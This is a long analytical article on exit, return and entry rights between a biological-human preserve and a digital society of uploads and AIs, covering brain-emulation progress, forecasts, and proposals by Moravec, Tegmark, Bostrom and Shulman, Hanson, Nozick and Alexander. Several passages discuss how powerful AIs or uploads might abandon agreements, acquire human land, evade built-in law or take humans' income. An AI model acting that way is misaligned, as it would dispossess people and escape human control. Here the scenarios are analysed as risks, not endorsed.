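# Exit and Migration Rights Between a Human Preserve and Digital Society

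## What would be separated, and what could cross

Some proposals for the long-term future set aside a human preserve, a territory or legal domain legally reserved for biological humans and their way of life, while a much larger population of minds runs on computers elsewhere. Those minds form digital society, whether they began as AI systems or as humans. A digital mind is any mind running on a computer that may have interests of its own. Exit and migration rights are the rules about who may pass between the preserve and digital society, and on what terms.

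Suppose a woman who grew up in such a preserve now wants to upload. A machine would copy the structure and working of her brain and run the copy, also called an upload, as a digital mind. Her brother wants her to stay because their parents are old, two families from their street have already left, and he thinks the school could close. The house next door is for sale, and the best offer comes from a digital mind that has never lived in the preserve.

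The woman's claim concerns her own life, and the bidder can fairly complain that the law excludes it because of what it is. But if the preserve grants every claim of these two kinds, the brother may have no preserve to live in. The preserve could empty if people leave or change faster than births and arrivals replace them. That would depend heavily on the retention rate, the share of children born there who stay as adults. Or newcomers could outnumber, outvote or outbid the residents until humans no longer control or recognise the place.

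### Why anyone proposes separation

The usual reasons for separation are speed, cost and copying. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, think it likely that digital minds with humanlike abilities could think at least thousands of times faster than people, given enough hardware. They also expect the cost of keeping one alive to fall far below the cost of feeding and housing a human. As an illustration rather than an estimate, they imagine an energy budget that supports one person for a month or ten digital minds for a year. Since software can be copied exactly, the supply of workers could grow until wages fell to what a machine needs to keep running, which may be less than a human needs to eat. In a single market for land and energy, humans would have to bid against these digital workers. A reserved domain removes some land and livelihoods from that market,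 and the roboticist Hans Moravec, for example, would keep Earth for biological humans. Taxes and transfers might protect people too, but separation is attractive because it doesn't depend on a yearly payment from the stronger party.

### The ways across

The simplest way for the woman to cross is to move, still a biological human, to territory that digital society runs. She crosses whole, but her house, relatives and vote stay behind. Nothing physical stops her from coming back, so her exit would be final only if a law made it so. Digital minds don't need air, food or hospitals, so she would depend on someone there choosing to supply them.

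Destructive upload, by contrast, would be a one-way exit, meaning one that law or technology makes impossible to reverse. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard way of mapping a brain synapse by synapse, which starts after death. Technicians fix the tissue chemically, remove the brain, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick and image each one. Software then traces the neurons from section to section, and people correct its errors. If the woman left this way, her sliced brain would stay in the preserve and a file would leave. Nobody could put the slices back together, and philosophers dispute whether she would survive the upload at all.

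If the scan instead left her alive, the preserve would lose no one. She would go home to the same house, and a second mind with her memories would begin a life outside. The brother would keep his sister, though she may feel that she paid for a journey somebody else took. This step would also be hard to reverse, because deleting the upload would end a mind with interests of its own. Such a scan is out of reach. It would have to capture a living brain in roughly the detail that slicing now gives, and even recording the activity of every neuron in a mammal's brain runs into severe physical limits, which Zanichelli and colleagues expect to persist for the foreseeable future.

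Enhancement is a change to a living human that raises abilities or lifespan beyond the normal human range. It counts as a crossing, even though the person doesn't have to travel, because a preserve for biological humans is defined by its residents' bodies as well as its territory. If a woman in the preserve takes a drug that doubles her memory, whether she has left depends on where the law draws the line. She might reach that line by small steps, none of which looks like emigration. She can stop taking the drug, and a surgeon can perhaps remove an implant, but an edit to an embryo's genes lasts for life, and the person who carries it did not choose it.

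Someone who leaves the preserve physically can return in the same body, but an upload would need a new one. If she came back in a robot, her mind would still run on a computer, so the border officer would be dealing with a digital mind. A biological body might satisfy the officer, but somebody would first have to grow a brain and write her memories into it. No known technique does that, and brain mapping only reads an existing brain. With either body, a copy of her could keep running outside, so she could live inside and outside the preserve at the same time. She could leave again the same day in a robot body, but in a biological body she could leave only by the routes open to everyone else.

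With remote presence, only signals cross the boundary. A digital mind can steer a robot through the preserve's market while its hardware stays elsewhere, and a resident can use a headset to visit a friend who has uploaded. Either side can end the visit by cutting the link, but whatever the visitor bought, taught or promised remains. Differences in speed make these meetings awkward, because a mind running a thousand times faster than a human would experience nearly seventeen minutes of waiting for each second the human took to reply.

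A digital mind settles in the preserve when its hardware or robot body comes to stay inside the border. The whole mind may move, or it may send a copy and remain where it was. Sending a settler back could be easier than deporting a human, because the authorities could transfer a file. But the settler's leases, debts and friendships would not transfer with it, and the settler may have made many copies of itself. A digital mind can also own a house in the preserve without settling there.

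### Exit, return and entry

The woman's claim falls under the right of exit, a person's right to leave the preserve, either by moving out or by changing into something it does not admit. If she later wants to live there again, she will invoke a right of return. The bidder is a digital mind that has never lived in the preserve, so it must ask for a right of entry, which is permission to visit, settle, own property or vote. A preserve could easily grant some of these permissions without the others. It could admit visitors without letting them buy property, or let them own houses but not vote.

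A right of exit means that the people who stay in the preserve may not stop a resident from leaving. It doesn't oblige digital society to admit her, and the right is of little use if no one will. It also doesn't include a right of return, so a preserve could let everyone leave and refuse to take anyone back.

Copying can make it unclear whether someone is returning or entering for the first time. Suppose the woman uploads and, ten years later, a week-old copy of the upload asks to come home. The copy remembers the street and the school but has never been there. Shulman and Bostrom remark that it may be unclear whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the person who served as the template. The answer determines whether the border officer is dealing with a returning resident or a stranger. A preserve that promised return to "the person who left" would have to settle the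 question in law, and might have to settle it for a hundred applicants with the same memories.

### Differences from ordinary migration

The closest evidence anyone has on these questions comes from human migration, and it is only an analogy. An emigrant to another continent is still the same kind of creature as the people at home. She gets hungry as often as they do, and if she regrets leaving, she can say so in terms they understand. An upload or a heavily enhanced person may have become a different kind of creature. Shulman and Bostrom warn that radical alterations of the human psyche risk destroying personal identity or other features of human nature that people value. Someone whose wants have changed that much may never wish to return, and their lack of regret would then be weak evidence that leaving was good for the person who chose it.

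A great deal of migration law and statistics assumes that a migrant can't be in two places at once. Each departure lowers one population by one and raises another by one, and each person casts one vote. But if an upload leaves the original alive, the exit doesn't reduce the preserve's population, and if uploads can be copied, one emigrant could return as many copies.

An upload running a thousand times faster than a human would also live through a thousand years during one calendar year away. Historical emigrants who came back after twenty years found their village changed, but the upload would find the preserve much as it left it and would have lived many times longer than anyone there.

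Finally, the crossing itself may kill. Sea voyages have often been deadly too, but people at home could learn about the danger from witnesses, death tolls and letters. If destructive upload ends the woman's life and starts another that remembers hers, the upload will still report a safe arrival, as will every other upload. Such reports therefore can't settle whether emigrants survive the crossing, however many there are.

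### How far the technology had got by late 2026

Nobody can yet upload a human being, or a mouse. Some claims to the contrary confuse simulation with emulation, which Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish. In their usage, a simulation matches a brain's outputs by any means. They give the example of a language model trained on a person's diary, which can imitate her style but will most likely invent an answer if asked about a childhood memory she never wrote down. An emulation, which is what the woman in the preserve wants, matches the outputs by reproducing the brain's internal causes at a chosen level of biological detail.

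Among animals with complex behaviour, brain emulation has advanced furthest in the fruit fly. A map of the whole adult female brain, with 139,255 neurons and some 50 million synapses, appeared in 2024. In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fly, and showed a virtual insect walking, cleaning its head and feeding. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, separates what came from the fly from what engineers added. The brain model takes from the map only which neurons connect and at how many points. A machine-learning system guessed the chemical type of each synapse, and every neuron has the same firing threshold and time constants, because no one can measure them cell by cell. When researchers tested the model's predictions on live flies, some held and some failed. Eon's own contribution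 was to join this model to a simulated body, and it had not released that part when The Decoder published *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. The virtual fly is progress, but it is still far from a copy of any individual fly's mind.

Maps have improved since. Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* reports a map of more than 166,000 neurons in the male's brain and nerve cord, published in a journal in September 2026. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly* describes an earlier map of the brain and nerve cord, which suggests that local circuits near the legs and wings often control behaviour, rather than a single command centre in the brain. If anything similar holds for people, an upload of the brain alone would omit part of the person.

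The largest densely reconstructed volume of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the whole. The entire mouse cortex has also been simulated, on a Japanese supercomputer, and the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* puts the simulation at almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses. The team built it from the institute's databases of cell types and connections, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It's Wildly Realistic*. Those databases pool measurements from many animals, so the simulation is a model of mouse cortex in general and not a copy of any particular mouse's. Eon says it will emulate a mouse brain within two years.

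The largest piece of human brain imaged in enough detail to show synapses is about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues count 104 fully checked neurons among its roughly 16,000 cells. They estimate that reconstructing one neuron cost about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At that price, reconstructing the roughly 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost about $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace than a larva's. Computing power is less of an obstacle. Tangermann reports in *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer* that a German team has shown that the JUPITER supercomputer can run a network with as many neurons and connections as the human cortex. He also quotes the mathematical physicist Thomas Nowotny, who objects that running a simulation as large as a brain does not amount to simulating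 the brain.

Brain implants are more relevant to enhancement than to uploading. Doctors have fitted cochlear implants and deep brain stimulators for decades, and in January 2024 Neuralink put its first device into a paralysed man, who learned to move a computer cursor by thought. These devices restore or replace a function the patient lacks. They don't lift anyone above the normal human range, so they would raise few problems at a preserve's border. They don't provide a way to upload a person either, because the best probes record only several thousand neurons at a time, and recordings in people come from tiny regions, in clinical settings.

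### When digital minds might arrive

The bidder for the house may not need any of this neuroscience. For *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025: 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, and 4 who claimed no specific expertise. They defined a digital mind more narrowly than the definition above, as a computer system with a capacity for subjective experience, and asked respondents to count only those whose capacity for welfare was at least roughly human.

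The median respondent gave a 90% chance that such minds are possible in principle. For the chance that one would exist by a given year, the medians were:

| By the end of | Median probability |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 4.5% |
| 2030 | 20% |
| 2040 | 40% |
| 2050 | 50% |
| 2100 | 65% |

These numbers should be given less weight because Caviola and Saad recruited largely through networks of people who already work on digital minds or AI safety. They say the sample probably overrepresents people who find the subject plausible or important. They also cite a larger survey, by Dreksler, Caviola and others, in which AI researchers and the American public both had a median date of 2050 for a 50% chance of AI with subjective experience. That somewhat supports the middle of the table, but nobody knows how to test for subjective experience, so the agreement could also mean that both groups are guessing.

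The respondents thought brain simulations were the most likely kind of system to be capable of experience, but they expected the first digital minds to come from machine learning. If they are right, claims to enter a preserve could arise well before anyone can leave one by uploading. Assuming the first digital mind was a machine-learning system built by 2040, the median forecast was that within five years digital minds would have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans. Respondents expected public support for full civil rights for these minds to still be limited after a decade, so a digital mind might have the money to buy a house years before it had the legal standing to do so.

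## The rules of movement in existing proposals

Rules determine whether the woman may upload, what she would give up, whether she could come home, and whether the bidder gets the house next door. Most writers who imagine humans living beside machine minds have specified only some of these rules. Someone would also have to enforce them against a society that thinks faster and owns more than the preserve does.

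### Moravec's Earth

Moravec's *The Age of Robots* (1993) sets out the most explicit scheme. He expects automated companies to do nearly all useful work by about 2050. Human voters tax these companies to fund a pension whose starting age gradually falls towards birth. People settle into small communities he calls tribes, and some of these imitate an earlier period, as the Amish do today. Only humans vote, and Moravec counts this among the very few advantages they keep.

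On this Earth a person may improve her health, appearance, strength, intelligence and lifespan within "broad human bounds". To go much further, or to become a robot, she must renounce her legal standing as a human. She then loses the protection of the companies' police, her subsidised income, her vote and the right to live on Earth. In return she receives a severance payment large enough for a comfortable homestead in space, after which she gets neither help nor hindrance from Earth. Under these rules, the brother in the preserve could not stop his sister from uploading, but she could not stay on their street as an upload.

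Moravec presents his rule that radically enhanced humans must leave Earth as a compromise. If the law banned radical enhancement, he thinks, some people would do it secretly, and their discovery could lead to ugly confrontations. If the law allowed everything, transformed humans who answered to nobody might trample the planet, deliberately or by accident. This reasoning justifies sending dangerous beings away, but the rule also covers harmless ones, such as an upload running slowly on a guarded computer.

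Moravec gives no rule on return. The leaver renounces residence on Earth, so the exit seems to be permanent, but he does not discuss someone who takes the payment, spends a few years in space and then has her enhancements removed. He does suggest that voters might let one copy of a leaver stay behind. A person loses residence by changing too much, and ordinary travel seems to be unrestricted, since he expects companies to sell humans luxury visits anywhere in the solar system.

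Machines on Moravec's Earth are servants. Robots work in people's homes, and companies own property and sign contracts. Moravec has few qualms about keeping even very superior machines in "disenfranchised bondage", because engineers can build a robot to enjoy the role. The bidder could perhaps own the house as a company, though it could never vote on the street's affairs. Moravec describes no way for a free digital mind from space to settle on Earth.

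Enforcement relies on the companies' own motives. The parts of a company's mind that judge outcomes would contain something like all of corporate law, including human rights and antitrust rules, so that the company has no desire to cheat. "Police" clauses would make law-abiding companies act together against a rogue one, by refusing it services or by using force. The law would also limit the powers that companies may sell to people, since a customer could otherwise use purchased powers to get around the restrictions.

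None of this binds the emigrants. Moravec uses "Exes" for both former humans and company divisions in space whose parent firms have failed. The former humans are free of mandatory law from the start. The former companies' built-in law gradually matters less as they redesign themselves without direction from human voters. He expects most Exes to behave decently because a long-lived being needs a good reputation. In a 1995 *Wired* article, quoted in Elon University's archive of predictions, he adds that robots will rarely go to war because "fighting wastes energy, and a third entity can eat the pieces". These reasons protect Earth less than they protect Exes from one another, because an Ex that needs nothing from humans loses little by having a bad name among them. Moravec suggests only that the police clauses might expand into a planetary defence against that danger.

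Moravec's later book *Robot* (1998) kept the central bargain. *Re: Disquieting transhumanism* (Fehlinger, 2001), a mailing-list post, quotes passages from it in which the banishment and severance pay remain and former humans are still free of mandatory law. Moravec, whose rules for a human preserve are the most detailed, writes in the book that the "genteel earthling lifestyle cannot last forever", because something that develops among the Exes will eventually harm it. The Futurist's *Robots* (1999), a review of the book, adds that people would own the robot companies only nominally, and that humans might end up like animals in a nature preserve, or pets.

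### Zones and borders

The physicist Max Tegmark puts the border on Earth. His book *Life 3.0* (2017) describes twelve possible outcomes of advanced AI, including one he calls the libertarian utopia. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises it as a world where humans, cyborgs, uploads and superintelligences live together peacefully thanks to property rights. Machine zones contain factories and computers but no biological life. In mixed zones, humans live among robots, uploads and people who are part machine. Human-only zones ban enhanced people and any machine as intelligent as a human.

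The human-only zones began when groups of human landowners privately agreed that nobody in their zones could sell to non-humans. The general protection of property covers that agreement, so the bidder can't buy the house. The woman could move to a mixed zone and upload there, and she would keep what she owned because property rights extend to every intelligent being. She would therefore lose much less by leaving than under Moravec's rules. The ban would then keep her out as an upload, and Tegmark doesn't say whether she could come back in a human body.

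The most powerful AIs enforce all this by agreement among themselves, and Tegmark doubts that they would continue. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had argued that machines would respect humans for having created them. Tegmark answers that humans owe their existence to their genes and still use contraception, which keeps those genes from being passed on. AIs could also get hold of the land without breaking any property law. They could offer owners a life of luxury for it, or encourage a political campaign inside a human-only zone to lift the ban on sales. A parent might well vote to lift the ban if the money from a sale would save a sick child. Birth rates might also fall until few humans remained. The preserve would then be swamped or emptied without anyone having broken a rule.

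Baum and Owe (2022), in *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, put the boundary much farther out. They would preserve Earth and its surroundings for humans and other existing life, and radically rearrange the rest of the reachable universe to produce as much moral value as possible. They argue mainly that this compromise requires either side to give up very little. The Milky Way alone has at least a hundred billion stars, so the preserve could include the whole solar system, or even the galaxy, and leave almost everything else for producing moral value.

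The compromise allows Earth's life no expansion beyond the boundary, which would close one form of exit. Baum and Owe set uploading aside to focus on cases where something clearly replaces humans, so their argument doesn't cover the woman's request. They address how to divide matter, and their division would be the same whether or not people could cross the boundary.

### Shares instead of territory

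The compromise need not involve land at all. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, divide resources between humans and "super-beneficiaries", digital minds with stronger morally relevant interests than any human has. They compare three policies:

| Policy | Share for humans | Share for super-beneficiaries |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% |
| B | 0% | 100% |
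| C | 0.01% | 99.99% |

A total utilitarian, who wants the largest possible sum of welfare, likes B best, but would find C about 99.99% as good if welfare rises in proportion to resources. An ordinary human point of view favours A, but each additional galaxy benefits a human less. Bostrom and Shulman think C may be more than 90% as desirable as A from this point of view, given the astronomical wealth that digital minds would make possible. They therefore find it attractive to make C more likely at the expense of both A and B. The 90% is an uncalculated judgement about what humans want, and they offer all their propositions tentatively.

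They also suggest three minimum levels for humanity, each with a weaker case than the one before. The first would give everybody access to at least a fantastically good life, including "posthuman" paths of development. The second would give every person one quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe, assuming no extraterrestrials have a claim. For eight billion people, this adds up to about 0.0008% of the total, less than a tenth of what humans get under C. The third and most ambitious would give existing humanity control of a significant fraction, for example 10%, a thousand times the share in C.

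The posthuman options amount to a right of exit, and Bostrom and Shulman attach no price to it. What happens to the shares is less clear. If an upload still counts as a member of humanity, the woman keeps her quadrillionth, and the human share could end up almost entirely in digital hands. If she doesn't count, she gives up a fortune much larger than Moravec's severance payment by uploading. If she can copy herself, somebody must also decide whether ten copies hold one share or ten. Bostrom and Shulman see the same difficulty in voting, and conclude that once someone can mass-produce minds to support any cause, a society must either change one-person-one-vote democracy or regulate the creation of minds.

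They have no rule on returning to a territory because they don't propose one. The closest equivalent is a safeguard for digital minds that alter themselves, in which an earlier saved state of the mind could observe the effects of a change and then approve or veto it.

Bostrom and Shulman offer more on enforcement than the other authors. They point out that if wars and revolutions kept their historical frequency but happened on digital timescales, a person would have to live through an implausible number of them in a normal lifetime. For instance, a society that ran a thousand times faster than humans and had one revolution per century of its own time would have one about every five weeks of human time. Human security would therefore require an extremely stable peace. Bostrom and Shulman suggest "treaty bots", AIs that would permanently enforce an agreement and would often need at least human-level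 ability.

Two parties who distrust each other could build such a bot together and make its workings clear to both. This fails if one of them can't detect flaws the other has hidden in it. Alternatively, the less capable party could design the bot and the more capable party could inspect it, but the less capable party must then be able to design a powerful enough bot. A human preserve would probably be the less capable party, so it would need help from digital minds it already trusted either way.

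### Hanson's economy without a preserve

The economist Robin Hanson would rather not have a border between the human preserve and digital society. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994) and *The Age of Em* (2016), he works out what would happen if engineers learned to copy human minds, creating "uploads", before they learned to build intelligence from scratch. In a debate with the bioethicist James Hughes (Hanson and Hughes 2006), he mainly argues that uploads would cost much less than humans. Employers would copy the capable uploads who would work for the least, and most humans would lose their jobs. Total wealth would still grow, so people who own shares or land could come out ahead. Hanson concludes that everyone could do better by accepting uploads, or at worst taxing them, than by trying to delay or segregate them.

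An argument against segregation applies directly to a human preserve, which is a form of segregation. In Hanson's economy, anyone who can pay the market price may become an upload. Digital minds need no permission to enter human domains, because no law reserves any for humans. A human who wanted to live among other humans would have to buy the land and keep up with the costs.

Hughes found the prospect frightening. He doubted most people would trust a boom in share prices to support them, and wanted a guaranteed basic income and regulation to slow the change. Hanson replied that it is hard to say who the deserving poor would be. Uploads would be the poorest per head, with wages that barely cover their hardware, but a group of copies might be rich collectively. Humans would have larger incomes but would need much more to stay alive. He also asked whether it should count against humans if they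 could become uploads and chose not to.

The brother would have to answer that question if he wanted public money to keep the school open. By Hanson's accounting, the brother has an expensive way of life and wants poorer beings to pay for it. Hughes could reply that nobody should have to change into another kind of creature to afford food. This dispute is about what people are entitled to, so Hanson's economics can't settle it.

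Humans might also lose their investments. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* objects that very intelligent uploads could be expected to find a way to take all the income from biological humans, who would then go extinct unless the uploads gave them welfare. Hanson answers in *The Age of Em* that uploads would rely on the same property law as humans and would endanger their own savings by breaking it. This is a fair reply to the fear of simple theft, but it is weaker if uploads can write a law that takes only from humans, since the uploads' savings would then stay safe.

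### Frameworks built on the right to leave

The philosopher Robert Nozick gave a general model for such designs in the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He asks the reader to imagine any world and the people in it. Each of those people can stay or imagine another world and move there, and the inhabitants of that world can do the same. Nozick calls a world stable if nobody in it can imagine a better one that would also last when its members are free to leave. A tyrant can't have a stable world because his subjects would leave. People also keep a newcomer only if they gain at least as much from her presence as they give up for it.

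This last condition works against a human who wants to emigrate, because a digital community whose members do every job more cheaply has little to gain from admitting her. But digital minds could offer the preserve a great deal, so the preserve would face most of the pressure to admit migrants.

Nozick proposes a framework of voluntary communities for the real world. Each community decides whom to admit and may impose restrictions on its members that would be unjust if a state imposed them on everyone. A preserve would fit easily into this framework. It could refuse the bidder, and also the woman if she came back, since Nozick gives her a right to leave but not to rejoin. A central authority would settle quarrels between communities and protect the right to leave. Nozick worried about children, who need to learn what other communities exist even though their parents may have joined a community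 to get away from those others. He also thought a free system would let a person sell himself into slavery. Such a system would presumably also let a resident sign a contract never to leave the preserve.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, made the idea more concrete in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014). In his proposal, people form small societies based on their own beliefs, and anyone may move to the one that suits them. A global body, UniGov, can override these societies, but *Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates* describes its mandate as very narrow. UniGov ensures that they all respect the right of exit, without which some could slide into slavery or the oppression of minorities. Alexander also lets each society decide how much contact it has with outside media, while UniGov makes sure that children know they may leave. Under these rules, a preserve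 could block advertisements for uploading but would have to let UniGov's people in to tell its children about it.

UniGov has to be stronger than any society it polices. Alexander can assume such a body in a thought experiment, but to be stronger than a digital society it would almost certainly have to consist of digital minds, and the preserve's residents would need some reason to trust them. Both frameworks are also designed for people who move from one place to another, and a right to leave does not determine when neighbours may treat an enhanced resident as having left.

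### Work from 2025 and 2026

Recent legal work would strengthen the position of a digital mind bidding on a house. *AI Rights for Human Safety*, in the *Virginia Law Review*, argues that basic private-law rights for AIs must come before any further regulation of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the general abilities of a human mind. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* recommends property and contract rights for such systems on economic grounds. With those rights, a digital mind could make an enforceable offer. To refuse it, a preserve would need an explicit exception, such as the ban on sales in Tegmark's human-only zones.

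The computer scientist David Duvenaud and his colleagues took up the wider problem at a workshop on 14 July 2025, named as Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*. Two of the talks concern who could enforce a border. According to *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes*, Morgan MacInnes argued that competition sometimes forces states to treat their own citizens badly, and Liam Patell answered with a model in which two states can reach an equilibrium that maintains welfare. Moravec and Tegmark both rely on many competing machines to keep the rules, so Patell's result for two states would not reassure the residents of their preserves. Richard Ngo, who expects future beings to differ greatly in power, suggested aiming instead for healthy unequal relations between them, like those of parent and child.

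The organiser who wrote the summary thought that nobody had yet proposed an especially plausible way for human interests to survive AGI, and that the best plan still seemed to be "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold". This is close to how Tegmark's human-only zones are supposed to survive, though Tegmark himself doubted that they would.

### The proposals compared

The proposals offer the least to people who want to return. Moravec does not mention them, and in Nozick's framework the community may reject them like any other applicant.

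| Proposal | Who may leave? | At what price? | Who may return? | Who may enter? | Who enforces the rules? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec's Earth | Anyone; those who exceed the bounds must go | Legal standing, income, protection, vote and residence, in exchange for severance pay | Unanswered | Robots and companies, without a vote; unanswered for Exes | Companies with built-in law |
| Tegmark's human-only zones | Anyone | No forfeit of property | Not uploads or enhanced people; unanswered for those who reverse the change | Not machines of human-level intelligence or above | Powerful AIs, by mutual agreement |
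| Bostrom and Shulman's shares | Everyone has posthuman options | Unanswered: an upload may or may not keep a human share | Unanswered | Unanswered for territory; possible limits on copies' votes | Treaty bots |
| Hanson's emulation economy | Anyone who can obtain an upload | The market price | No border to cross | Any digital mind, since no law reserves a human domain | Property law shared with uploads |
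| Nozick's framework | Anyone not bound by contract | Whatever the person has agreed to | Anyone the community accepts | Anyone the community accepts | A central authority |
| Alexander's Archipelago | Anyone | Unanswered for uploading | Unanswered for people who have changed | Unanswered for digital minds | UniGov |

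## Whether people may be stopped from leaving the preserve

Most of these proposals assume a right of exit, but the brother in the preserve has reason to question it. If his sister uploads, their parents will lose someone who would have looked after them, the school will come closer to shutting, and the neighbors will have a little less reason to stay. He could fairly ask why her wish to go should outweigh these losses.

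### The right to leave a country

International law supports his sister. Article 13 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) gives everyone the right to leave any country, including their own, and Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights makes this binding on the states that have joined it. In *General Comment No. 27* (1999), the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant, says that the right covers permanent emigration as well as travel, and that a state may not make it depend on why the person is leaving. The woman would not have to convince a border officer that uploading was a good reason. The committee also says that the state must issue her a passport and protect her from private interference. A woman's freedom to move must not depend on a relative's decision, according to the committee, so her brother has no veto. The committee also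 criticises governments that ask would-be emigrants for supportive statements from family members or employers.

The covenant permits restrictions to protect national security, public order, public health or morals, or the rights and freedoms of others. A government has to write them into law, show that they are necessary for one of those purposes and choose the least intrusive measure that could work. The committee thinks a state fails this test if it keeps someone in merely because she holds state secrets. The brother's best argument rests on the rights of others, but he would have to show that he has a right to his sister's presence, not just that he would benefit from it. A ban on all emigration would be even harder to defend. The committee says that restrictions must remain the exception, and a preserve would make them the norm if it kept everyone in to ensure its own survival.

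A future preserve might never sign such a treaty, and nobody wrote these articles with uploading in mind. Whether its residents ought to have a right to leave depends on the reasons for that right.

### Why a comfortable community can be a prison

The philosopher Daniel Sharp (2023), in *The Right to Emigrate*, thinks the right rests on several grounds. One is that some people need to escape a state that fails to protect their basic rights. This explains refugees' claims, but if it were the only ground, Norway could stop its citizens from leaving, because they are already safe. A well-run preserve could do the same.

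Confinement also reduces people's freedom, since their plans and attachments may lie abroad. Sharp discusses an objection from the political theorist David Miller, who holds that people are entitled to an adequate range of options, not the best possible range. If Miller is right, a large and prosperous country could confine its citizens and still leave them enough options. Sharp thinks that counting options misses part of the wrong. He imagines a world with one enormous country, Macroland, and a few tiny Microlands. If Macroland lets nobody out, its people lose very few options, yet confining them still seems especially wrong. A human preserve would more likely be a Microland beside a far larger society, so its residents would lose most of their options. The argument from freedom is therefore stronger for them than for Macrolanders, though Miller could still reply that life in the preserve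 offers enough.

Sharp adds an argument from equality. Even in a good democracy, officials have much more power than the people they govern, and one way to escape that power is to leave. He compares an unequal marriage in a society that bans divorce with the same marriage where divorce is easy. The wife is much worse off where she can't divorce, even if her husband treats her no differently. The claim that a community nobody may leave is a prison is partly right for the same reason. The preserve might have kind officials and residents who mostly want to be there, but they would still need those officials' permission to live any other life. People who never leave also benefit from the right to leave, because a government that could lose them has more reason to listen to them.

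Sharp considers the objection that an emigrant only exchanges one state's power for another's. He replies that being unable to escape a particular ruler is worse than being unable to escape having some ruler. This reply is less comforting when the new rulers think a thousand times faster than the emigrant did, because she might end up more subordinate than she was at home. That risk is a reason for her to hesitate, but it doesn't give the officials she wants to escape the authority to decide for her.

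The right to leave also gives the most leverage to people who can leave most easily. Sharp admits that the rich could threaten to emigrate unless they got their way. He suggests that states reduce the underlying inequality and pay some of the moving costs for people who can't afford them, but a preserve that did this would be paying to shrink its own population.

### Whether a right to move covers a right to change

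Sharp defends a right to leave a state's territory, which he distinguishes from leaving a social group, renouncing citizenship or shedding one's obligations. Uploading is different from all of these, and some of his grounds support it better than others. The interest in freedom extends to it fairly easily, since becoming an upload may be the woman's most important plan. The argument from equality supports letting her cross the border but not giving her a brain scan, because she can get away from the preserve's officials by moving in her present body.

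If digital society won't supply air, food and medicine to biological humans, a resident of the preserve could leave only by uploading. Banning uploading would then confine her as effectively as refusing her a passport, which the UN Human Rights Committee says may deprive a person of the right to leave. By the same reasoning, a right to leave the preserve would have to include a right to upload.

She may also want to change her body or mind without leaving the preserve, and for that she needs a right over both. In *Morphological Freedom* (2013), based on a talk he gave in 2001, Anders Sandberg derives such a right from the rights to live and to seek happiness. People differ about what happiness is, so they need freedom to pursue it in their own ways, and that freedom means little if somebody else controls their bodies. People whose idea of a good life requires a different body must therefore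 be free to change the one they have. Sandberg calls this right morphological freedom and includes the brain in it, because he thinks that freedom of thought implies freedom of brain activity.

Morphological freedom, the right to change one's body or leave it unchanged, is a right to be left alone. Nobody has to provide a scan to someone who wants to upload, and nobody may force one on someone who doesn't. Sandberg thinks the freedom to change one's body and the freedom to refuse changes support each other. People who only fear a new medical technology may stop defending laws against it once it becomes familiar, but people who also want to use it have a lasting reason to defend everyone's control over their own bodies. If so, a preserve that banned uploading might weaken the principle that protects its residents from compulsory uploading.

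Sandberg restricts his argument to informed, consenting adults, and he lists deliberate changes to the brain's motivational systems among the troublesome cases. These cases may be rare among humans, but an upload might be able to edit its own motives whenever it liked. The woman's consent as a human could cover the first step, but we could infer little from it about the later ones.

It is also unclear how much the right can outweigh. In the 2001 talk, Sandberg held that no social circumstances could justify overruling it. The New Atlantis objects that morphological freedom is an attempt to push modern liberalism to its "furthest logical extreme". Sandberg is more moderate in his later paper, *Morphological freedom and the limits to transforming the body*, where he accepts that a person's other moral duties limit what she may do with her body. He also says that if the right rests on autonomy,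 it can't cover changes that undermine autonomy. Becoming an upload on hardware owned by an employer who is free to edit or delete the upload might be such a change.

Other critics think a right to be left alone gives people too little. Sandberg cites Carrico, who argues that real consent requires conditions such as trustworthy information, healthcare and a guaranteed income. In the economy Hanson describes, some people would upload because they could not earn enough to eat. By Carrico's standard, they would not have consented, even though nobody forced them.

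The right to move and the right to change together give the woman a strong claim to upload, but they don't settle where she may do it. A preserve could forbid uploading inside its borders and let her leave to do it, much as a dry town lets people drink elsewhere. Sandberg would still object to the ban, but the woman could accept it as long as somebody outside would admit her in her present body.

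### What those who stay would lose

The brother's case resembles one side of the debate about brain drain, the emigration of skilled people from poor countries to rich ones. The philosophers Gillian Brock and Michael Blake took opposite sides in their 2015 book *Debating Brain Drain*. *Justice, Fairness, and the Brain Drain* (Blake and Brock 2016) reports that Ghana trained 250 nurses in 2000 and lost 500 to emigration. In 2002 Malawi lost 75 nurses, 12% of its total, to the United Kingdom alone.

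In a review of *Debating Brain Drain*, Avery Kolers sets out the losses that Brock describes. When skilled people emigrate, their country loses what it spent on training them and the taxes they would have paid. It also loses their skills and services, and people who could build and sustain good institutions. Brock considers this last loss the most serious because she thinks justice is impossible without such institutions.

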